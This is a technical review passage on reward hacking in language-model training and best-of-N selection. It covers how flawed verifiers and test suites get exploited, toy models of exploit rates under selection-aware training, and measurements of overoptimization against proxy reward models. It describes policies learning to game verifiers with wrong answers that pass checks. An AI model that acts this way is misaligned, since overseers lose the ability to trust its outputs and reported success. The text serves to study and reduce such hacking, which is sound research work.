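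Making a verifier more accurate on exceptional answers can also lower the true reward of the selected answer. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The verifier makes normal errors with variance 4 on answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, but scores all others perfectly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors, because no errors raise the scores of exceptional answers. As selection gets stronger, the selected answer's true reward approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best ordinary answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The corrected limit still supports their point, since the true reward would grow without limit if the verifier were equally noisy on every answer.

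Even one flaw in the verifier can make best-of-N selection return exploits often when N is large. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit that the verifier scores above all other answers, best-of-32 returns an exploit about 3% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so about 63% of the time.

Selection with a pass-or-fail verifier is simpler because all passing answers tie. Drawing more samples for a given prompt moves accuracy steadily from the accuracy of a single sample towards the fraction of passing answers that are correct. Accuracy falls only if passing answers are correct less often than failing ones. An exploit of a test suite can therefore limit the gain on a prompt, but it can't make accuracy rise and then fall as more samples are drawn.

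### How far selection can move the output

Let u again be an answer's rank, the share of the policy's answers that it beats. All N draws rank below u with probability u^N, and differentiating this gives the factor familiar from BOND, N · u^(N−1), by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers:

log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

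The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the winner. The result is 2.5 nats for N = 32 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

Many papers used this formula as an exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. If a policy has two equally likely answers, selection can at most make one of them certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N draws. Beirami and colleagues also show that the verifier ranks the selected answer above a single draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 97% for N = 32.

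The factor N · u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so selection can make an answer at most N times as likely. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee such a limit. If a trained policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to 1% and scales down the rest proportionally, the divergence is only 0.15 nats. Best-of-16 can have a divergence of 1.8 nats, but it could raise that answer's probability to at most 16 in a billion.

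This difference matters when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mainly show that when training uses a KL penalty and scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the starting model. These policies put a tiny probability on answers with enormous scoring errors, and their true reward may be no better than at the start. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids this severe failure for rewards whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), because the winning score can grow no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). This limits the score but doesn't guarantee a gain in true reward.

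### When true reward peaks

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse the shape of the curve without assuming a particular error distribution. Their theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", makes three assumptions:

- Every answer has a distinct score, so that scores can be converted to evenly spread ranks u.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative.
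- A stronger setting of the selection method shifts probability smoothly towards higher ranks, as best-of-N does.

The theorem concludes that the expected true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. Write r(u) for the average true reward of answers at rank u. The slope of r at the two ends of the ranking determines which of four regimes applies:

| Regime | r(u) at the lowest scores | r(u) at the highest scores | Expected true reward as N grows |
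|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Falls |

So hacking is inevitable only if true reward falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring answers. A verifier can be imperfect without having this flaw. Wahi gives the simplest example, a verifier that adds the same constant to every true reward, which makes every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly.

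The theorem also needs r(u) itself to turn at most once, a condition that Khalaf and colleagues don't state. Suppose the only correct answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and those in the top 1%. A verifier could produce this pattern by overrating fluent but wrong answers while giving its highest scores only to complete solutions. Best-of-3 is then right 63% of the time, best-of-25 only 29%, and best-of-300 95%. Accuracy turns twice as N grows, although the example meets the theorem's stated assumptions. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that holds for a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N.

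In practice, N also starts at 1, while the first column of slopes describes what happens as N approaches zero. If true reward rises over the worst tenth of answers and falls over the rest, the table predicts hacking. But the peak can be below N = 1, and then every additional sample makes the result worse.

These conditions matter for choosing N. A developer who sees true reward fall between N = 3 and N = 25 might stop at 3. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, would also stop there if its search settled on the first peak.

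### Is best-of-N optimal?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N, with N chosen well, makes the best possible use of an imperfect verifier. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare it with a better policy π*, and measure how far the selected answer's expected true reward falls short. They find that two quantities matter. The first is the verifier's root-mean-square error ε on answers from the starting model. The second is coverage, which measures how readily the starting model produces the better policy's answers:

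C = the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over answers y from π*

If π* always gives the one correct answer, and the starting model gives it one time in fifty, then C = 50. A small C therefore means good coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by N. For ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 10,000. One such verifier overrates one answer in a hundred by 0.1 and scores the rest perfectly. At N = 100, there is a 63% chance that the candidates include an overrated answer, and selecting it can lower the reward by up to 0.1.

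Huang and colleagues show that this growth can actually occur. For any sufficiently large N, they construct a case where best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best N, its worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rate is ε, which their own method, pessimistic selection, achieves. Leaving constants and coverage aside, the shortfalls at ε = 0.001 are 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for pessimistic selection. Best-of-N nearly matches the faster rate if π* makes no answer vastly more likely than the starting model does, as in the example with one correct answer.

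Allowing several final answers doesn't remove the problem. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that submits its k highest-scoring answers, of which only the best counts. The worst-case shortfall still grows with N, as √(N · ε²/k), until it reaches a constant.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a kinder verdict, although Adam Block is an author of both papers. They argue that numerical rewards are often artificial, because people usually train reward models on comparisons between two answers. They therefore measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the starting model. They measure the verifier's error by ε_pw, roughly the chance that it orders two of the starting model's answers wrongly. The shortfall in win rate is then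 at most a constant multiple of

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + a coverage term that shrinks as N grows

No method that works by sampling and scoring can improve on best-of-N with the best choice of N by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The earlier hard cases matter little for win rate because they depend on rare answers with unusually high true reward. Missing such an answer can greatly lower the expected reward but hardly affects the win rate, which counts large and slight improvements equally.

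Both papers find that best-of-N can get worse when N is too large. If answers are either right or wrong, the two measures of success are equivalent, and both papers find best-of-N optimal with a well-chosen N. They differ over graded rewards, where the better measure depends on the application. Win rate suits a comparison of two summaries, but it suits code less well if some failures are much worse than others, because it counts a harmless bug and a destructive one as the same loss.

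Neither result shows a developer which N to use, because the best value depends on coverage and verifier error, which the developer usually doesn't know and which vary between prompts. The bounds are also loose for weak verifiers. If a verifier misorders one pair in ten, the first term of Sriraman and Block's bound exceeds 1 at N = 5, ignoring constant factors, so the bound provides no guarantee.

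### Assumptions that fail under training

All these results treat the policy as fixed. Training for selection breaks several of their assumptions:

- **Verifier error.** Both optimality papers measure error on the starting model's answers. A trained policy may write other kinds of answer, on which the verifier could be much less accurate, or more accurate.
- **The N-fold limit.** Selection still multiplies an answer's probability by at most N, but it now starts from the trained policy's probability. If training raises an exploit from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, and the verifier scores it highest, best-of-32 returns it 28% of the time instead of 0.3%.
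- **The error distribution.** Training can move probability towards answers that the verifier overrates, or away from them. Even if errors were normal and independent of quality at the start, they might not stay that way.
- **The shape of r(u).** Training changes which answers fill the top ranks. An N that was at the peak before training may be well past it afterwards, or short of it.
- **Separate prompts.** Best-of-N starts afresh with every prompt. Wahi notes that weight updates last, so a policy that learns an exploit on one problem can use it on others.

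Training also changes coverage, which can help. In the example with C = 50, training might raise the correct answer's probability from one in fifty to one in five. C then falls to 5, so the system needs about a tenth as many samples to find that answer. It can therefore use a smaller N, which exposes it to fewer of the verifier's errors.

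## Theory of training for selection: when verifier errors are rewarded and when they are punished

Training for selection can make exploits more or less common, depending on how the training reward changes when the policy writes slightly more of them. A toy model of a single prompt gives an exact answer. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, and several of its assumptions fail for real language models.

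### Three kinds of answer to one prompt

A sample is correct with probability c, an exploit with probability e, and otherwise an obvious failure. The verifier scores exploits at 1, correct answers at 0.8 and failures at 0. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Let c = 0.2, e = 0.01 and N = 32.

Before training, best-of-32 returns an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens 1 − 0.99³² = 27.5% of the time. It returns a correct answer 72.4% of the time and almost never returns a failure.

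Suppose first that the verifier's score is also the training reward. The selected answer's expected score is

S = 1 − 0.2 · (1 − e)^N − 0.8 · (1 − e − c)^N

The score falls short of 1 by 0.2 when the batch contains no exploit, and by another 0.8 when it contains no correct answer either. Moving a little probability from failures to exploits, or from failures to correct answers, changes S at these rates:

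∂S/∂e = N · [0.2 · (1 − e)^(N−1) + 0.8 · (1 − e − c)^(N−1)]

∂S/∂c = N · 0.8 · (1 − e − c)^(N−1)

Now suppose that the verifier still selects, but the training reward is the true reward of the selected answer. Its expected value is T = (1 − e)^N − (1 − e − c)^N, the chance that the batch contains a correct answer and no exploit. The rates become

∂T/∂e = −N · [(1 − e)^(N−1) − (1 − e − c)^(N−1)]

∂T/∂c = N · (1 − e − c)^(N−1)

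| N | Score as reward: exploits | Score as reward: correct answers | Ratio | True reward: exploits | True reward: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 0.37 | 8.4 | −13 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 4.7 | 0.017 | 270 | −23 | 0.021 |

With the verifier's score as the reward, the gradient favours exploits over correct answers by 1.25 to 1 in ordinary training and by about 270 to 1 at N = 32. Most of the change comes from correct answers losing their value, rather than from growth in the exploit's own advantage. One more correct answer raises the selected score only if the other 31 samples are all failures, which happens 0.07% of the time. There is a 73% chance that the other 31 contain no exploit, and in that case one more exploit raises the score, though usually by only 0.2.

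Ordinary training on the true reward gives exploits and failures the same reward, zero. Selection-aware training on the true reward instead penalises exploits, because an exploit, unlike a failure, displaces a correct answer. This is why Chow and colleagues hope that a policy trained this way can tolerate its verifier's errors.

In the remaining arrangement, a reliable check both selects and rewards during training, and a weaker verifier selects at deployment. The training objective is 1 − (1 − c)^N, which doesn't contain e, so training neither rewards exploits nor penalizes them more than other wrong answers.

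### Pressure fades as exploits spread

The figure of 270 to 1 describes the start of training. Once most batches contain an exploit, another one adds little to the selected score:

| Exploits among single samples | Push towards exploits at N = 32 | Exploits among selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 | 27.5% |
| 3% (about 1/N) | 2.5 | 62% |
| 6% | 0.94 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 97% |
| 20% | 0.006 | 99.9% |

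Ordinary training on the verifier's score pushes towards exploits with a constant strength of 1, so above an exploit rate of about 6% it pushes harder than selection-aware training does. After a long training run, a developer who looks only at single samples might find that the selection-aware model exploits the verifier less than the ordinarily trained one. But when even 10% of candidates exploit the verifier, nearly every selected answer is corrupted.

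The penalty for exploits also shrinks as they become more common. With the true reward, the push on exploits is −23 when they make up 1% of samples, −1.2 at 10% and −0.0005 at 30%. At 30%, removing one exploit from the batch doesn't help, because the verifier will pick another. Training on the selected answer's true reward can therefore keep a rare exploit from spreading, but it gives almost no signal for removing a common one.

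The protection also depends on N. If training at N = 32 reduces an exploit to one sample in 10,000, best-of-32 returns it 0.3% of the time, but a deployment with 1,024 samples would return it about 10% of the time.

### Adding a KL penalty

The gradients above ignore the penalty for leaving the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the exact optimum when training maximises max@k minus β times the KL divergence:

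π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(S(r(y))/β), where S(r) = k · ∫ F(s)^(k−1) ds, taken up to r

F(s) is the share of the final policy's answers that score s or less. The same policy is therefore the optimum of ordinary training on the transformed reward S. Balashankar and colleagues had proved that such a transformed reward exists when the objective is a win rate after selection. In the toy model, S for an exploit equals ∂S/∂e and S for a correct answer equals ∂S/∂c, with both derivatives evaluated at the final policy instead of the starting one.

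Solving for the final policy with β = 0.5 gives the results below. The selected rates are calculated with the faulty verifier choosing among 32 samples at deployment.

| Training | Single samples correct | Single samples that are exploits | Selected answers correct | Selected answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.0% | 72% | 28% |
| Ordinary, verifier's score | 53% | 4.0% | 27% | 73% |
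| Selection-aware, verifier's score | 19% | 6.0% | 14% | 86% |
| Ordinary, true reward | 65% | 0.4% | 87% | 13% |
| Selection-aware, true reward of the verifier's choice | 21% | almost 0 | 99.9% | almost 0 |
| Pass@32 with a reliable check | 21% | 1.0% | 73% | 27% |

Training for selection increases exploitation in the two rows that use the verifier's score and almost eliminates it when the reward is the true quality of the answer the verifier selects. In the last row, pass@32 training with a reliable check never rewards an exploit, yet it leaves twice as many exploits among the selected answers as ordinary training with the same check. With 20% of samples correct, 32 tries nearly always include a success, so pass@32 training barely changes the policy. Ordinary training continues to raise the share of correct answers, which reduces both failures and exploits.

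With a weaker penalty, selection-aware training produces fewer exploits than ordinary training on the verifier's score. At β = 0.1, ordinary training ends with exploits in 27% of single samples, and best-of-32 then returns an exploit more than 99.9% of the time. The corresponding rates for selection-aware training are 10% and 97%. The two objectives give equal exploit rates at a β of about 0.3. So selection-aware training amplifies exploitation only relative to ordinary training that stops early or stays close to the starting model, even in this model, which seems designed to make it look bad. When both kinds of training go far enough, almost all the selected answers are exploits.

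### Verifiers that only pass or fail

The toy verifier ranks exploits above correct answers, but a test suite that only passes or fails programs can't. With such a test suite, selection awareness therefore gives exploits no advantage over correct answers to the same prompt.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state the corresponding result for ordinary training with a KL penalty. At the optimum, any two equally rewarded answers to a prompt keep the same relative odds as under the starting model. Training therefore makes accepted answers more likely overall without changing their proportions. If one in ten accepted programs was wrong before training, one in ten is still wrong afterwards. Matrenok and colleagues' result extends this to pass@k, because their transformed reward is also the same for all accepted answers.

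Each prompt's weight in the gradient does change. It is N · (1 − a)^(N−1), where a is the prompt's acceptance rate. At N = 32, the weight is about 17 for a prompt with a 2% acceptance rate, 0.03 at 20%, and 10⁻¹¹ at 60%.

Passes may be false more often on the low-acceptance prompts. Suppose a policy writes exploits at a similar rate on all prompts, while its rate of correct answers varies with difficulty. If 1% of samples are exploits, they make up one pass in 60 on a prompt with a 60% acceptance rate, but half the passes on a prompt with a 2% rate. This pattern might not hold if hard problems come with more thorough test suites, or with tests that are difficult to pass by accident.

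The effect on the whole collection is easy to calculate for two prompts. On the easy prompt, the verifier accepts 60% of samples and 5% of those are exploits. On the hard prompt, it accepts 2% and half are exploits. With β = 2, the optimum of each objective is:

| | Easy prompt accepted | Hard prompt accepted | Exploits among all accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
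| Ordinary training | 71% | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| Pass@32 training | 60% | 7.6% | 10% |

The share of exploits on each prompt is the same in all three rows, but the share pooled across all accepted answers rises, and selection-aware training raises it more. Li and colleagues found the same kind of drift in ordinary training. In their test environment, the pooled share rose by 0.057 under pure filtering, so they report averages of per-prompt shares.

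On the hard prompt, pass@32 training gives users more exploits, which are wrong answers that look right, but it adds just as many correct answers. Both mostly replace failures, so the extra exploits don't make pass@32 training a bad choice here.

By the end of training, the pass@k objective doesn't always push harder on difficult prompts than ordinary training does. Matrenok and colleagues describe its effect as changing the strength of each prompt's KL penalty from β to β/(k · (1 − a*)^(k−1)), where a* is the final acceptance rate. With the weaker penalty β = 0.5, the hard prompt's acceptance rate rises to 13% under ordinary training and only 11% under pass@32 training. The difference is larger on the easy prompt, which reaches 92% under ordinary training and 60% under pass@32 training.

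### Errors in a graded score

As with a single kind of exploit, the sign changes in the normal model, where the score is the true reward (standard deviation σ_R) plus independent error (standard deviation σ_ε).

Suppose training can change the spread of the errors, for instance by moving the policy towards a style of answer that the verifier judges erratically. With σ_R = 1 and N = 32, doubling σ_ε from 1 to 2 raises the selected score from 2.93 to 4.63 but lowers the selected true reward from 1.46 to 0.93. Selection-aware training therefore favours the erratic style if it uses the score and avoids it if it uses the true reward. Ordinary training neither favours nor avoids it, because a wider spread doesn't change the average score of a single sample.

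The selected score depends only on the sum of the variance in answer quality and the variance in verifier error. If the two variances are equal, a policy trained on the score gains as much from a small increase in the spread of verifier errors as from the same increase in the spread of quality. This is a drawback of the diversity that selection-aware training encourages, since the score can be the same for a batch with one excellent answer and a batch with one badly overrated answer.

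Ordinary training can also reward graded errors. If the verifier overrates one style by 0.1 on average, switching to that style raises the expected score by 0.1, with or without selection. Training for selection keeps this reward for consistent errors and adds one for variable errors.

### Selecting twice

A developer might train a model to imitate best-of-N and then also use best-of-M at deployment. The selection compounds, as it does in BOND's repeated rounds. If the imitation is perfect and the verifier is the same both times, the result is best-of-NM from the starting model, because all M draws fall below the u-quantile of the starting model's verifier scores with probability (u^N)^M = u^(NM).

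In the toy model, the starting model writes exploits in 1% of samples. A model that perfectly imitates its best-of-32 output does so in 27.5% of single samples. Selecting the best of four samples from this imitator raises the rate to 72%. Selecting the best of 32 raises it to 99.997%, because this is equivalent to selecting the best of 1,024 from the starting model. Neither imitating best-of-32 nor selecting the best of 32 looks extreme by itself, and the developer could easily count only the second as selection.

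Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their log-rank reward is less open to hacking than a raw score, partly because it punishes bad answers more than it favours the very best. The toy model partly supports this. A correct answer's log-rank is 0.23 above a failure's, but an exploit's is only 0.01 above a correct answer's, so imitation mainly removes failures. That 0.01 difference is still enough for a second round of selection to pick out the exploits.

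Repeated selection does less damage with a pass-or-fail verifier, because it doesn't change the share of exploits among accepted answers to a prompt. Best-of-NM also no longer describes the process accurately if the second stage uses a different verifier, because an answer that exploits the first verifier may score poorly with the second.

### When a reward error has little effect

The calculations so far assume that probability can move freely between kinds of answer. But a language model computes a number called a logit for each option and turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The gradient on an answer's logit has the answer's own probability as a factor, so training has little immediate effect on answers that the model rarely writes.

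Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use this property to sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. They analyse ordinary training with exact gradients on a single prompt. Two kinds of error are usually benign:

- **Low scores.** If an answer's wrong score is still below the policy's starting average, the answer generally doesn't gain probability.
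- **Rare answers.** If the starting policy almost never writes an answer, a wrong score for it hardly affects training over a limited time. To guarantee this, Shang and colleagues require a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Suppose the toy model has one logit for each of its three kinds of answer. In ordinary training on the verifier's score, the initial push is 0.126 on the correct answer's logit and 0.008 on the exploit's. Exploits score higher, but the push on the correct answer is about 15 times as large because correct answers are 20 times as common. In best-of-N training with N = 32, the push is −0.007 on the correct answer's logit and 0.047 on the exploit's. Weighting by probability reduces the exploit's 270-to-1 advantage, but training still switches from favoring correct answers to favoring exploits.

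Another result from Shang and colleagues explains how long ordinary training can avoid exploiting verifier errors. They prove that gradient training can stall around a common answer with a fairly good score before it reaches a rarer answer with the best score. Their example scores the best answer 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The delay grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer.

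Shang and colleagues present the stall as an obstacle because the top-scoring answer in their example is the best one. In the toy model, the top-scoring answer is the exploit, so the stall protects against it. Ordinary training first shifts probability toward correct answers, and exploits begin to gain on them only once failures are about half as common as exploits. Selection-aware training largely removes this protection. When correct answers are common, a rare exploit's logit rises about N times as fast as in ordinary training, so an error that stays harmless for 3,200 steps of ordinary training might stay harmless for only about 100 steps at N = 32.

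The same shift makes other errors less harmful. Suppose the verifier gives a rare kind of wrong answer a score of 0.5. This is above the starting policy's average score of 0.17, so ordinary training makes the answer more likely. Under selection-aware training with N = 32, such an answer is almost never the best in its batch, so its logit falls. Selection-aware training therefore reduces the harm from errors in the middle of the verifier's range but increases the harm from errors at the top. Which objective leads to more hacking depends on where in that range the verifier's mistakes lie, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy.

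Wahi illustrates how the effect of optimising against a flawed verifier depends on how common the overrated answers are, using exact calculations for five possible outputs. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.31. When the verifier overrates two rare outputs, best-of-N raises the true reward to 0.68 before lowering it to 0.10 as N grows, and optimising the score under an increasingly weak KL penalty gives a similar rise and fall. When the verifier instead overrates the most common output, both methods lower the true reward from the start. Similarly, in the experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the effect of rewarding a particular wrong behaviour depended mainly on how often the model already showed that behaviour and how well the behaviour agreed with the true reward. In one test, a verifier that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the right answer did more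 damage than one that accepted a range twice as wide around the right answer.

### Random errors

An exploit must also work repeatedly for the policy to learn it. Fixed test suites meet this condition because a program that wrongly passes once will pass every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that such programs look like honest attempts, and distinguishes these persistent, task-specific errors from random noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on verifier errors, reports that random errors mostly delay learning, while false passes that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors also lower final performance.

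Those findings concern ordinary training, but random false passes could weaken the training signal much more under a selection-aware objective. Suppose that 2% of a policy's answers to a prompt are correct and the verifier accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 10%. In ordinary training, the rate at which expected reward rises with the share of correct answers falls from 1 to 0.9. In pass@32 training, it falls from 17 to about 0.6, because most batches of 32 answers now contain a false pass and already count as successful. The policy learns no exploit, since all wrong answers have the same chance of passing, but it loses nearly all of the extra signal that pass@32 should provide on hard problems.

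### Common answers gain on rare ones

Gradient steps in softmax training may also change the odds between accepted answers to a prompt, which a pass-or-fail verifier leaves unchanged at the KL-penalised optimum. Moya and colleagues work out the case with one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer. The exploit's share of accepted answers grows when the exploit is more common than the correct answer and shrinks when it is less common. Pass@N training multiplies the same gradient by the prompt's weight, which keeps the direction of this drift but makes it 17 times as fast on a prompt with a 2% acceptance rate.

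The comparison is between individual answers, not between correct answers and exploits as groups. A correct program can take many forms, while an exploit might be a single stock phrase. Suppose one exploit has a probability of 1%, and the correct answers have a total probability of 2%, split evenly among 20 versions. Each correct version then has a probability of 0.1%, and the exploit becomes more likely relative to every one of them.

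Moya and colleagues show that when answers share features, exploits can gain even from a minority position if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct ones. In their small simulation of ordinary training on verifier acceptance, correctness improved over the recorded period when exploits initially made up 10% of accepted answers, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

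### Many prompts, one set of parameters

The toy model assumes that samples are independent and that every sample has the same chance of being an exploit. Draws for one prompt are independent given that prompt, but exploit rates differ between prompts. An average rate of 1% gives a selected exploit rate of 27.5% at N = 32 only if every prompt has that rate. If a tenth of the prompts have a 10% rate and the rest have none, the selected rate is 9.7%. If one prompt in a hundred always produces an exploit and the rest never do, the selected rate is 1%. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that pass@k can't exceed the value calculated from the average success rate. Formulas that use an average exploit rate therefore overstate how much selection adds.

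Prompts also share the model's parameters, so an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. Li and colleagues show how this can suppress an exploit as well as spread it. A wrong answer becomes more likely with training on prompts where the verifier accepts it, and less likely with training on prompts where the verifier rejects it. They trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one designated wrong answer per problem. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, although results varied widely between runs. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

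Their analysis covers ordinary training. Training for selection could change the result, because pass@N weights prompts differently. Suppose that a model writes the same wrong answer 1% of the time on ten prompts, and that updates transfer equally between them. On one prompt, the verifier accepts 2% of the model's answers, including this one. On the other nine, it accepts 60% but rejects this one. In ordinary training, the first prompt contributes +0.0098 to the update on the wrong answer and the other nine contribute a total of −0.054, so the exploit becomes rarer. In pass@32 training, the first contributes +0.17 and the others almost nothing. The model already solves those nine prompts often enough that pass@32 gives them almost no weight, so they no longer discourage the exploit. None of the published experiments discussed here isolates this effect, and it would disappear if the exploit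 were also rejected on many hard prompts.

Barakat and colleagues document a related conflict that occurs with reliable rewards. The pass@k and ordinary gradients agree on any single prompt, but their averages over prompts can point in opposing directions if improving the hard prompts tends to harm the easy ones. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8 in five runs. Over 500 steps, pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while single-sample accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the two gradients fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.25 at the end.

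## Measurements of overoptimization

In theory, true reward can rise steadily, level off or fall as selection or training gets stronger. Researchers test which happens with real verifiers by varying the amount of optimization and grading the results with a check that plays no part in the optimization.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N with N up to 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10 nats). With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward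 kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold reward well. With d = √KL, the gain over the starting policy is

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models, and this β isn't the strength of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

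In the winner's curse model, d is a natural unit because the winning score grows roughly in proportion to it. The expected maximum of N normal draws is roughly √(2 log N), and the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1. With normal, independent errors, the gold reward would also grow roughly in proportion to d, but more slowly, so the downward bend needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the bend comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's score is a less reliable measure of quality.

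"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots its coefficients without listing the values, so this example uses invented ones. Let α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 for best-of-N. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. The gain at that point is α²/(4β) = 0.75 standard deviations of the gold score. The table compares this curve with one for a worse reward model, whose β is twice as large.

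| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, β = 0.12 | Gold gain, β = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

With the better reward model, 16 samples give about four fifths of the maximum gain, and going past the peak loses little of it. Doubling β only halves the peak gain but lowers the best N from about 1,400 to 12, because N grows exponentially with the divergence. A value of N that suits one reward model may therefore be far too large for another. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger.

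For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, where the gain is β · d. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.15, the peak is at a KL divergence of 28 nats and the gain is 0.79. Reducing β to 0.12 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain there to 1.24. Gao and colleagues found that a single α fits proxies of all sizes, so only β changes with proxy size. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning started with a lower gold reward than best-of-N but eventually reached a higher peak.

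Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't change the gold reward, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. It did gain less, because it started from a higher gold reward.

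These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, slightly higher than "A sponge". The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, and the curves don't measure how far its scores depart from human judgment.

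### Training on preferences without a numerical score

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall. They used three such methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured the models' win rates against the dataset's own summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Some runs that moved far from the starting model peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fit about equally well.

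*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once.

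The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating. Those policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their best and final versions, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the best version would beat the final one about 59% of the time with a 60-point gap and 68% with a 130-point gap.

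Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the policy trained against the later version was worse. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't determine how much optimization a verifier can withstand, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers that the set doesn't contain.

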